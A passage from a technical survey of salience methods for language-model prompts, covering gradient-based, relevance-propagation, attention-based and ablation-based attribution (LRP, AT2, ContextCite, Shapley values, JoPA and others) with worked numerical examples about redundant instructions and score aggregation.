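Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the model. At every layer it divides the score among the numbers that produced it, and each number's share is its relevance. Where a layer multiplies its inputs $z_i$ by weights $w_{ij}$ and adds them up to get $z_j$, the shares follow the contributions to the sum:

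$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For $f = 3a + b$, the relevance to divide is 2.3, and $a$ gets 0.3 and $b$ gets 2, as with gradient times input. The two methods differ at activation functions, the curves that networks apply to individual numbers. Where a curve has flattened out, its slope is close to zero, so gradient times input passes almost nothing back. LRP still passes back all the relevance, because the curve has only one input.

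Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, need further rules for attention. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys and applies a softmax to get weights, then multiplies the values by those weights. The formula above doesn't cover these steps because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the prompt.

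AttnLRP, the version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues developed, gives each of the two factors half of the relevance. The half that goes to the attention weights has to travel back through the softmax. If $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the matching output and $R'_i$ is the relevance arriving there, then $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

Some relevance is lost at the softmax. A softmax over $N$ zeros still gives every token a weight of $1/N$, and Achtibat and colleagues treat that default weight as a constant that receives some of the relevance. The scores therefore add up to the logit only approximately.

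AttnLRP needs a single backward pass with altered rules. Arras and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient times input produces the same scores once the software modifies the gradient at certain operations, which makes the method simpler and faster to run. Tan and colleagues, whose map showed too little influence from the word "commas", used this form of AttnLRP. They also applied it to transcripts of agent tasks averaging more than 12,000 tokens, though only on models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. New model designs may need new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, a version that follows the record of basic operations that gradient software already keeps.

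LRP's characteristic failure is that it can give different maps to two networks that always produce the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4. A network can start by multiplying the first two numbers or the last two, and the answer is 24 either way. The table compares the LRP scores with those of the other methods, using a baseline of zero.

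| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computing $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computing $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Setting the input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The last number to enter the product gets half of the relevance, and the other two share the rest. Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on how the output responds to the input. You and colleagues also built two small attention networks that computed identical results from images of handwritten digits but multiplied in a different order. The correlation between the networks' AttnLRP maps was 0.79, whereas their Integrated Gradients maps were identical. These networks had no softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax separates the multiplications, so the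 same experiment isn't possible and the size of the effect there is unknown.

The softmax rule introduces errors of its own. You et al. trained BERT, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They compared its salience maps with the effect of hiding one token at a time. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for an earlier version of LRP, which avoids passing relevance through the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The correlation for Integrated Gradients was about zero on both short and longer reviews.

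Treating attention as constant is a risky remedy for prompts. In the shop example, the word "Sunday" in the question should matter mainly because it directs the model's attention to the Sunday hours. A method that holds attention weights constant gives "Sunday" no credit for this. If the assistant did answer correctly, the resulting salience map could show "Sunday" as pale and mislead the developer about what the model had used.

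### Are attention weights an explanation?

It is tempting to skip all this and colour the prompt by the attention weights themselves, which the model computes anyway.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice. Across a range of language tasks, they found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. If a network classifies a film review the same way whether it attends mostly to "hate" or mostly to "movie", the weight on "hate" can hardly explain the classification.

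Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. They proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether attention helps the model at all. Another trains the same model from several random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the resulting attention weights performed poorly when transferred to a simpler diagnostic model, so the learned weights had evidently captured something about the task that the substitutes had not. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace hadn't disproved the usefulness of attention for explanation.

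A year later, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why the dispute needed settling. The studies involved examined whether attention weights faithfully represent each input token's responsibility for a prediction, usually to inform a developer. Salience methods are designed to measure that responsibility, so choosing attention over them requires a reason.

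It is difficult to find a good reason to use attention weights for prompt debugging. They don't reflect the values that a head averages or how the rest of the network processes the head's output. They also aren't specific to a target, as Achtibat and colleagues note. When the shop assistant is about to write the time, the model uses the same attention weights to compute the logits of both "nine" and "ten", so a map of these weights can't show why the model favored one over the other. Much of the weight also goes to attention sinks. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace indirect routes, but it still ignores everything except attention.

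### Fitting attention to ablation data

Attention may still be useful if one knows which heads to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) looked at individual heads while a model answered a question about field goals in a football report. One head attended strongly to the distances of the field goals, and two others to seemingly unrelated words. The usual approach of averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

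Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. If $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that this head pays to segment $i$ of the prompt while the model writes the target, the salience score is

$$S_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

The coefficients come from ablation data. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid about half of the tokens at random, measured how probable the original reply still was, and repeated this 32 times. They chose the coefficients so that the scores of the remaining tokens predicted those probabilities as well as possible. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, but the developer does it only once, and new maps require no further ablations.

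Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, the gradient norm and a more compute-intensive method that runs new ablations for every reply. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini for replies based on documents, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for tracing answers back to its written reasoning. AT2 beat average attention and the gradient norm throughout. It did about as well as the per-reply ablations, which needed at least 32 forward passes per reply to match it. On one GPU, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. Coefficients trained on general examples worked about as well as those trained on the task at hand.

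The researchers also used the scores to improve answers. For 4,000 questions that each required two passages hidden among irrelevant ones, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and ran the model again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by the method with 32 ablations.

These results answer part of the 2019 criticism by showing that attention weights can predict the effect of removing text, provided that ablations are first used to identify which heads to rely on. The comparison somewhat favours AT2, since it judges every method by the effect of ablation, which AT2 is trained to predict. It also leaves out AttnLRP. When the target is a single token, AT2, like raw attention, gives "nine" and "ten" the same map, because the attention weights at that step are the same for both words. AT2 is therefore better for finding which document a sentence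 came from than for explaining why the model picked one word over another.

### Jacobian Scopes and HETA

Two methods from 2026 go back to gradients. The first extends what a gradient map can explain. Just before a model computes its logits, it summarises everything it has read in one list of numbers, the final hidden state $y$. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how far a small change to a token's embedding can move $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

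$$S_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of every number in $y$ with respect to every number in the embedding of token $t$. The software never needs to build the full matrix, because one backward pass computes the vector-Jacobian product for every token.

The choice of direction determines what the map explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the target's logit, so it is the same as the gradient norm. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction spreads the logits further apart, so this map shows which tokens control the model's confidence.

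Fisher Scope explains the whole set of probabilities for the next token. It uses the curvature of a measure of how much those probabilities change, because the measure is zero for the unaltered prompt and can only rise from there, so its gradient there is zero. Liu and colleagues calculate directly from the logits the direction in which a small move of $y$ alters the probabilities most. This suits cases with no single right word. When a small Llama model translated an awkward phrase from Dante, its predictions spread over several wordings, and Fisher Scope attributed them to the source phrase as a whole. A map for one of those wordings would have depended on which one the researchers picked.

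To test the maps, the researchers zeroed out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. One of the Scopes did significantly better than the best of the older gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the margins were mostly small. On a dataset that requires clues from a long passage, the average drop for the smallest Llama model was 1.32 with Fisher Scope and 1.28 with gradient times input, against 0.26 for random tokens. With the largest Gemma model, Integrated Gradients did best on translation.

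Fisher and Temperature Scopes performed well in this test without being given the correct word. A developer could therefore use them before choosing a target, for example to see what made an answer uncertain. They take little compute; in one example, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. But the scores have no sign, and they still depend on slopes at the real prompt, so saturation can also cause these methods to give an important token a low score.

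Saturation is the problem that Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, set out to solve. HETA combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$S_i = M_i \,(\beta H_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention flows from the token to the target across the layers, accounting for the size of the values that the attention carries. $H_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change near the token's embedding. $K_i$ is the change in the next-token probabilities when the software masks the token. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

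The argument for curvature is that a function can have zero slope at one point and still change a short distance away. However, curvature misses some of these changes. At $x = 2$, $\min(x, 1)$ has zero slope and zero curvature. Pramanik and colleagues give the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$ for strongly negative $z$ as an example. At $z = -5$, its slope and curvature are both about 0.007, although moving $z$ to 0 would raise the function from 0.007 to 0.69. In cases like these, only the masking term can detect the influence, and masking is a form of removal. Because $M_i$ multiplies the other two terms, a token with little attention flow gets a low score even if masking it has a large effect.

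Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and report that it did much better than nine other methods. They didn't compare it with AttnLRP. The main tests alter the input in proportion to each method's scores and measure how the predictions change. With GPT-J on one dataset, HETA scored 10.3 and the best alternative scored 2.05. HETA probably has an advantage in these tests because its scores already include the effect of masking.

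Another test joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and asked a question about the science. The score was the salience on the science passage minus the salience on the story. HETA again came first, with 4.80 for GPT-J against 3.60 for the next best method. HETA's salience values are never negative and should add up to 1 in each example, so the difference could not exceed 1. The published scores must therefore be on some other scale, which makes the size of the lead hard to interpret.

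HETA is also slow. The masking term needs a separate run for every token, so a long prompt takes thousands of runs, and the curvature needs further passes. To reduce computation, Pramanik and colleagues approximate the curvature within overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter model they do this only in the last six layers.

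## Salience measured by removing or replacing text

A developer can also measure the influence of part of a prompt from outside the model, by removing that part and seeing how the output changes. An edit that deletes, masks or replaces text for this purpose is called an ablation.

These methods divide the prompt into $n$ segments, which may be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and keep or remove each segment as a unit. Let $N$ be the set of all segments, and let $v(K)$ be the attributed quantity when the model receives only the segments in $K$. In the shop example, $v(N)$ is 0.72, the probability of "nine" given the full prompt. There are $2^n$ possible subsets $K$. The methods differ in which subsets they test and how they turn the results into one score per segment.

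### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one segment, measures the effect, and puts the segment back before removing the next:

$$S_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Deleting one segment at a time takes $n + 1$ runs, one for the full prompt and one for each of the $n$ segments. Each score is exactly the drop the developer would see after deleting only that segment. No other method can do better at finding the one sentence whose removal lowers the reply's probability most, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note in *ContextCite*. But long prompts need many runs. In one of the paper's datasets, the prompts contain Wikipedia articles with an average of 166 sentences and a maximum of 872.

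Leave-one-out also can't show what two segments do together, because it tests each segment only while all the others are present.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for classifiers. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words remain. The fit gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its salience score.

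ContextCite adapts this idea to generated replies. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Make a shortened version of the prompt by keeping or dropping each sentence with a probability of one half. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. For each version, compute the probability $p$ of the original reply, or of the sentence in the reply that needs explaining.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, where $k_i$ is 1 if the version contains sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't:

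$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i k_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are the salience scores. The left-hand side replaces the probability because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of weights can take any value. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero.

That penalty lets ContextCite use so few runs. Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are sentences. But a statement in a reply usually depends on only a few sentences, and with the penalty, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of those relevant sentences and only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. ContextCite found the two sentences mainly responsible with 32 runs, while leave-one-out would have needed 99.

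Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every version equal weight, so its scores reflect the removal of half the text as much as the removal of one sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the original reply. The runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every sentence of the reply. The method also works with single words, but the linear model is then less accurate, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

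### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, the rule starts with no segments and adds them one at a time, crediting each segment with the change it causes when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the rule averages over every possible order:

$$S_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

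The bracket is the effect of adding segment $i$ to the segments in $K$. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those segments come before $i$.

According to *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), the scores are guaranteed to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ when the model always gives the same output for the same input. This is completeness with an empty set of segments as the baseline. The same condition guarantees that segments that make the same difference to every version get the same score, and that a segment that never makes any difference gets zero.

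However, the formula requires running the model on every version of the prompt. This takes $2^n$ runs if the program stores and reuses each result, and $n$ times as many if it doesn't. Naudot and colleagues also test a variant that takes less compute. It slides a window along the prompt and computes Shapley values for the segments inside the window, while keeping all the text outside it.

| Method | Model runs | 10 segments | 20 segments | 100 segments |
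|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| LIME or ContextCite | set by the developer | e.g. 32 | e.g. 32 | e.g. 32 |
| Shapley in windows of 3 | up to $8(n - 2)$ | 64 | 144 | 784 |
| Exact Shapley | $2^n$ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{30}$ |

The window can miss repeated instructions in long prompts, which is a serious drawback. If the same instruction appears on the first and last pages, no window contains both copies, so one always remains in the prompt while the method tests the other. Both then score zero, as they would with leave-one-out.

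Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of versions of the prompt. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, and gives more weight to versions that keep very few segments or nearly all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with ContextCite, which weights all versions equally. ContextCite found sentences whose removal had a larger effect, especially when there were few runs.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential cost by computing exact Shapley values for a simpler predictor that stands in for the language model. The predictor finds tokens in the documents whose preceding words resemble the reply so far, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. This makes the calculation fast, but the scores describe the simpler predictor rather than the language model. A token can score highly because it follows a similar phrase, even if the language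 model would have written the same word without it.

### Redundant and jointly necessary instructions

Two small cases with invented numbers show how the methods can disagree. In the first, the prompt contains "Answer in French" twice, and either sentence is enough to get a French reply. Here $v$ is the probability of a French reply. In the second, the model needs two lines of the shop prompt to answer correctly: "The Hill Street shop follows timetable C" and "Timetable C: Sundays from ten". Here $v$ is the probability of the correct answer, "ten".

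| Case | $v$(neither) | $v$(A) | $v$(B) | $v$(A and B) | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 each | 0.45 each |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 each | 0.4 each |

Two segments have only two possible orders. In the French case, whichever sentence comes first gets 0.9 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.45. In the timetable case, the line that comes second gets the whole 0.8, so each averages 0.4.

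Leave-one-out correctly predicts that deleting either of the French sentences alone changes nothing, while the Shapley scores show that both matter. A developer who wants the assistant to stop answering in French has to remove both.

In the timetable case, the leave-one-out scores are more useful. Each line correctly scores 0.8, because deleting either one destroys the answer. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the total effect, so they can't represent shares of the credit. The Shapley scores do add up to the total effect, but a developer who read 0.4 as the effect of deleting a line would underestimate it by half.

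The Shapley scores for the two cases are also nearly the same, although the prompts need opposite treatment. A developer who sees two segments with similar Shapley scores should therefore run the prompt without each one and without both. The four values give a direct measure of how the segments interact:

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −0.9 for the French sentences and +0.8 for the timetable lines. A negative result means that the segments can replace each other, and a positive result means that they work better together or only together.

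A linear model fitted to all four versions gives the same scores as Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.4, but the two methods disagree when there are more copies. If five sentences ask for French, Shapley values give each of them 0.18. If the linear model is fitted to versions that drop each sentence with a probability of one half, any one sentence makes a difference only when the other four are all missing, which happens in one version out of 16. Each sentence then gets a weight of about 0.06, so all five look unimportant even though together they fully determine the language.

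Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to have trouble when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few of the shortened prompts and checking how well the linear model predicts their results. For the two French sentences, the fitted model predicts 0.23 when neither is present, although the true value is 0. A developer who saw an error that large could tell that the scores hide an interaction.

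### How often prompts repeat themselves

Carefully written documents can be redundant too. Reports describe their charts in the text and repeat their main numbers in a summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents, taken from a public benchmark that lists where each answer comes from. For about 20% of the questions, the document also stated a required fact outside the listed location. A check by human reviewers suggested that the true share was closer to a third. In financial reports it was about half.

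The researchers then gave four models six pages at a time and hid parts of them. When the pages included another copy of the fact, the models kept 76–94% of their correct answers with only the listed passage hidden, and 20–53% with every known copy hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, kept 94% and 53%. A developer who tested only the listed passage would usually have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact in it. The percentages are rough, since they come from 25 to 32 correct answers per model on pages chosen to include a copy.

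Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with 128 removals on one of the models. On questions without copies, the passage with the answer ranked 2.7 on average. When there was a copy, the listed passage ranked 13th on average and received about a third of the usual score. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally does, so ContextCite was dividing the score among them.

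The practical remedy is to look for copies of a fact before removing anything. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might state it, and check each one. Hiding everything it found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies that the researchers had marked. Even fewer answers survived when they hid every passage that shared a key number or phrase, but this covered three times as much of the page, much of it unrelated. Neither procedure can show which copy the model used, because hiding one copy, the other or both gives the same results whichever one the model read.

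### Searching for combinations

Another approach is to search directly for the group of tokens that matters most. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is needed with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If leave-one-out removes "doctor", the model can guess it from "patient", and vice versa, so both words get low scores and "his" gets the highest.

Joint prompt attribution, or JoPA, looks for the $k$ tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the original reply the most, where the developer chooses $k$. Trying every combination would take too long, because even 100 tokens form 161,700 groups of three. Instead, JoPA computes one gradient and starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest slopes. It then repeatedly swaps a token in the group for one outside it, choosing at random but favouring tokens with large slopes, and keeps the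 swap if the probability falls further.

Chang and colleagues tested groups of three tokens on two 7-billion-parameter models. On news texts with Llama 2, removing JoPA's three tokens cut the probability of the original reply to 60% of its former value. Removing the three tokens that scored highest with leave-one-out cut it to 91%, hardly better than the 94% for three random tokens. JoPA also came first in the other tests, but by less. With Vicuna on the same news texts, the figures were 32% for JoPA and 38% for leave-one-out.

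JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while leave-one-out took 20 to 30 minutes. The difference probably comes more from the software than from the methods, because the leave-one-out program reprocessed the reply token by token for each removal.

JoPA returns a group of tokens without individual scores, and it doesn't show whether the tokens duplicate or complete each other. The developer also has to guess $k$. If a prompt repeats an instruction four times, no group of three can remove it. JoPA needs a gradient, which limits it to open-weight models. *SPEX* (2025) instead looks for interactions among many inputs with a Fourier transform designed for functions in which only a few combinations matter.

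### Measuring the change in a closed model

All these methods need a number for $v$. ContextCite and JoPA use the probability of the original reply. Interfaces to closed models generally provide log-probabilities, if any, only for text the model has just written. The developer therefore can't get the probability of the original reply under a changed prompt, and has to measure how far a new reply is from the original instead.

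*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks one token at a time and compares three measures of how much the reply changes. The first uses the log-probabilities of the original reply's tokens at each position of the new reply. The second measures the similarity between two embeddings, each representing the meaning of a whole reply. The third counts how many tokens the replies share. In tests of sentiment classification with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the embedding measure worked best.

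The log-probability measure may have done worse partly because of how it handled missing data. GPT-3.5 returned only the most likely tokens at each position, and when an original token was not among them, Dong and colleagues entered a log-probability of zero. Zero is the logarithm of 1, so the formula treated the missing token as certain. Masking an important word could then lower that word's score instead of raising it. A developer using such an interface can avoid this by entering a very low value instead.

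Embeddings can miss factual errors. "We open at nine" and "We open at ten" have similar embeddings because they are close in meaning, although only one of them is right. To measure a factual error, a developer can define $v$ more strictly, for example as 1 if the reply contains the wrong time and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over several runs. Shapley's rule works for any $v$, but it doesn't determine which $v$ captures what matters about a reply. This is one reason for scepticism about Shapley values here. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that they have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

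Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* presents PIZZA, one of several tools that apply these ideas for developers. It removes or replaces tokens and measures the change in either the probability or the meaning of the output. In one example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John then enters the room. GPT-3.5 was asked to say in one word what John thinks is in the box, and it answered incorrectly. The tokens in the label scored only 0.09 each, whereas "apple" scored 0.36 and the words of the instruction "Answer in 1 word" scored between 0.14 and 0.31. Changing that instruction led to a better answer.

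To save runs, PIZZA can begin with large chunks of the prompt and divide only those with high scores. This is efficient when only a few tokens matter, but it could miss repeated instructions. If two chunks contain the same instruction, removing either one alone has no effect, and the search drops both before it reaches the sentences inside them. PIZZA also has no access to the tokenizers of closed models, so it splits the prompt with GPT-2's, and its tokens may not match the model's.

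Mozilla.ai's *Smarter Prompts for Better Responses* describes an even simpler tool, prompt-saliency, which masks each word and compares the embeddings of the replies. When the team asked GPT-4o for a Python function that computes factorials, "factorial" scored highly but "Python" didn't. GPT-4o wrote Python even when the prompt named no language. When the team asked for a different language, its name scored highly.

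The word "Python" was redundant, like a repeated instruction, but only because the model used Python by default. Words can also be redundant because they state facts that the model learned in training. A developer who deletes such a word to save space is relying on a default that the next version of the model may not have.

### Noise from random runs and random samples

When a closed model samples its tokens at random, some of the measured change between replies is due to chance. This randomness also breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up to the total change in score. With two segments, A and B, the formula for A adds half of $v(A)$, the score when only A is present, and the formula for B subtracts half of it, so the two terms should cancel in the sum. If the program runs the A-only prompt separately for each formula and gets 0.9 the first time and 0.7 the second, these terms leave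 an error of 0.1 in the sum.

Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by running each version once and storing the result. They warn that this can make the model look more consistent than it is, because one unusual reply affects every score that depends on it. Averaging several runs of each version gives a better estimate but takes more computation, and the scores still may not add up exactly. When their models sampled tokens at random, Shilpika and colleagues ran each prompt 500 times before removing anything, then explained the most frequent reply.

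The measure of similarity can add noise too. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports that a language model grading whole answers gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same to human readers. *MaxShapley* instead splits the displayed answer into key points and has a model judge how well each source supports them, which avoids generating new answers. However, this measures which sources support the answer, not which ones led the model to write it.

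A developer can estimate the noise by running the unchanged prompt ten times and comparing the replies. If removing a segment changes the reply no more than rerunning the unchanged prompt does, that segment has no measurable influence.

Choosing random versions of the prompt is a separate source of error. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) always includes the versions with one token missing and adds a random sample of others. It measures how similar each new reply is to the original reply by comparing their words, giving more weight to rarer ones. A token's score is the average similarity for the versions that contain it minus the average for those that don't.

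This can go wrong in a small sample. Suppose that $v$ is 0.9 whenever token A is present and 0 otherwise, and that token B has no effect. The sample has four versions, two with both tokens, one with A alone and one with neither. The average is 0.9 for the versions with B and 0.45 for those without it, so B gets a score of 0.45 because it appears only in versions that also contain A. A linear model fitted to the same four versions accounts for both tokens at once and correctly gives 0.9 to A and 0 to B.

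Horovicz and Goldshmidt saw this kind of noise in their own tests. Adding a small random sample, such as 20% of all versions, barely improved agreement with the full calculation and could make it worse. Results clearly improved only from about 40%, which means about 400 runs for a 10-token prompt and 420,000 for a 20-token one. At the low sampling rates that a long prompt allows, TokenSHAP uses little more than the versions with one token missing, so it ranks tokens much as leave-one-out does. Even with every version included, the difference between two averages equals the weight in a fitted linear model, not the Shapley value. For the five French instructions, that weight was 0.06, while the Shapley value was 0.18.

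Sampled scores can therefore vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's ranking of passages was only moderately stable when they increased the number of removals from 64 to 128, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already warned of overlooked uncertainty in LIME. A simple test is to compute the scores twice with different random samples. If the top segments change, the developer needs larger samples or fewer segments.

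### Broken text and fluent replacements

A more fundamental problem is that any deletion, random or not, can leave text unlike most of what the model was trained on. Removing words from "The movie was bad" may leave "movie bad", and the model's output may then reflect the broken grammar rather than the missing words. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with the points between its baseline and the real prompt.

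Deleting whole sentences causes less damage but can still change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about where Charlie lives, but it also makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection by replacing words instead of deleting them. The method chooses which words of a text to keep unchanged, as LIME does, and a language model replaces the rest so that the result reads naturally. Each choice produces one new text, so a change in the classifier's output corresponds to a known set of replaced words. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase freely, which could change vocabulary, grammar and tone at once.

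LIME-LLM creates 20 variants of the original text for each explanation. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to choose replacements that preserve the classifier's prediction in half of the variants and push it towards a different category in the other half. The method then fits a linear model, giving more weight to variants that stay close to the original in wording and meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They compared the scores with the words human readers had marked as important. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5.

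| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, ahead of even Integrated Gradients, which has access to the classifier's internals. But the results are weak evidence that broken text caused LIME's poor scores. On hate speech and grammar, LIME did much worse than chance, which noise alone wouldn't explain. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.664 and 0.745, better than LIME-LLM. LIME's scores therefore contained information about the marked words but tended to rank them below the others, perhaps because of how the comparison handled positive and negative scores.

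The test also measures plausibility, since it compares the scores with human judgement and not with what the classifier used. LIME-LLM may have an advantage here unrelated to fluency. It masks words that are likely to be important, such as strong expressions of sentiment, and prompts Claude for replacements that would change the classifier's output. The scores may therefore partly reflect which words Claude treats as important, and those are probably close to the ones a human reader would choose. Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested the method on models that generate text or on long inputs.

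Replacement also tests something slightly different from deletion. Deleting "nine" from the opening hours shows what the assistant would say without a time, while replacing it with "eight" shows whether the assistant copies whatever time is there. For single words, replacement is often more informative, and it keeps the sentence intact. For a whole instruction or document, it matters less that deletion can leave broken text, because the developer may be considering that very deletion and needs to know how the model would respond to the shortened prompt that customers would then use.

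## Grouping tokens and reading the colours

An ablation method can score a whole sentence by removing it, but a gradient method scores each token separately, and a prompt of several pages has thousands of tokens. Tenney and colleagues give two reasons why people struggle to read salience maps at this level. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, so one word may have several colours. Many tools also draw each token in a separate box, and the added borders and spacing make the parts of the prompt hard to recognise. Sequence Salience displays the prompt as running text and combines the scores into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or custom units. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, suggests using paragraphs to find the most influential example in a prompt, then switching to sentences to find which part of it matters.

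### Sum, mean or absolute sum

The rule for combining token scores can change which segment ranks first. The table applies four rules to three invented segments.

| Rule | Passage: 40 tokens at 0.02 | Instruction: 3 tokens at 0.2 | Mixed: +0.5, −0.5, +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Absolute sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

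The sum ranks the long passage above the instruction, although each token in the passage has only a tenth of the influence of a token in the instruction. The mean reverses that order, but it gives a low score to long sentences with one decisive word. If one token scores 0.6 and 29 others score zero, the mean is 0.02. The mixed segment ranks last by the sum and first by the sum of absolute values, because its two strongest tokens have opposite signs and offset each other in the sum.

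Only the plain sum preserves completeness, meaning that if the token scores add up to the change in the logit, the sentence scores do too. Sequence Salience uses the sum, which Tenney and colleagues acknowledge may make long segments look too important. They saw no major problem in their examples, where stopwords and punctuation didn't get high scores. Even so, a short instruction that matters could rank below a long passage.

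Other tools use the mean. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM toolkit in which one method, Token Highlighter, averages the token scores in each word, phrase or sentence. Walker and Ewetz average over all pairs of a token in one sentence and a token in another. Two tools can therefore produce different sentence maps from identical token scores.

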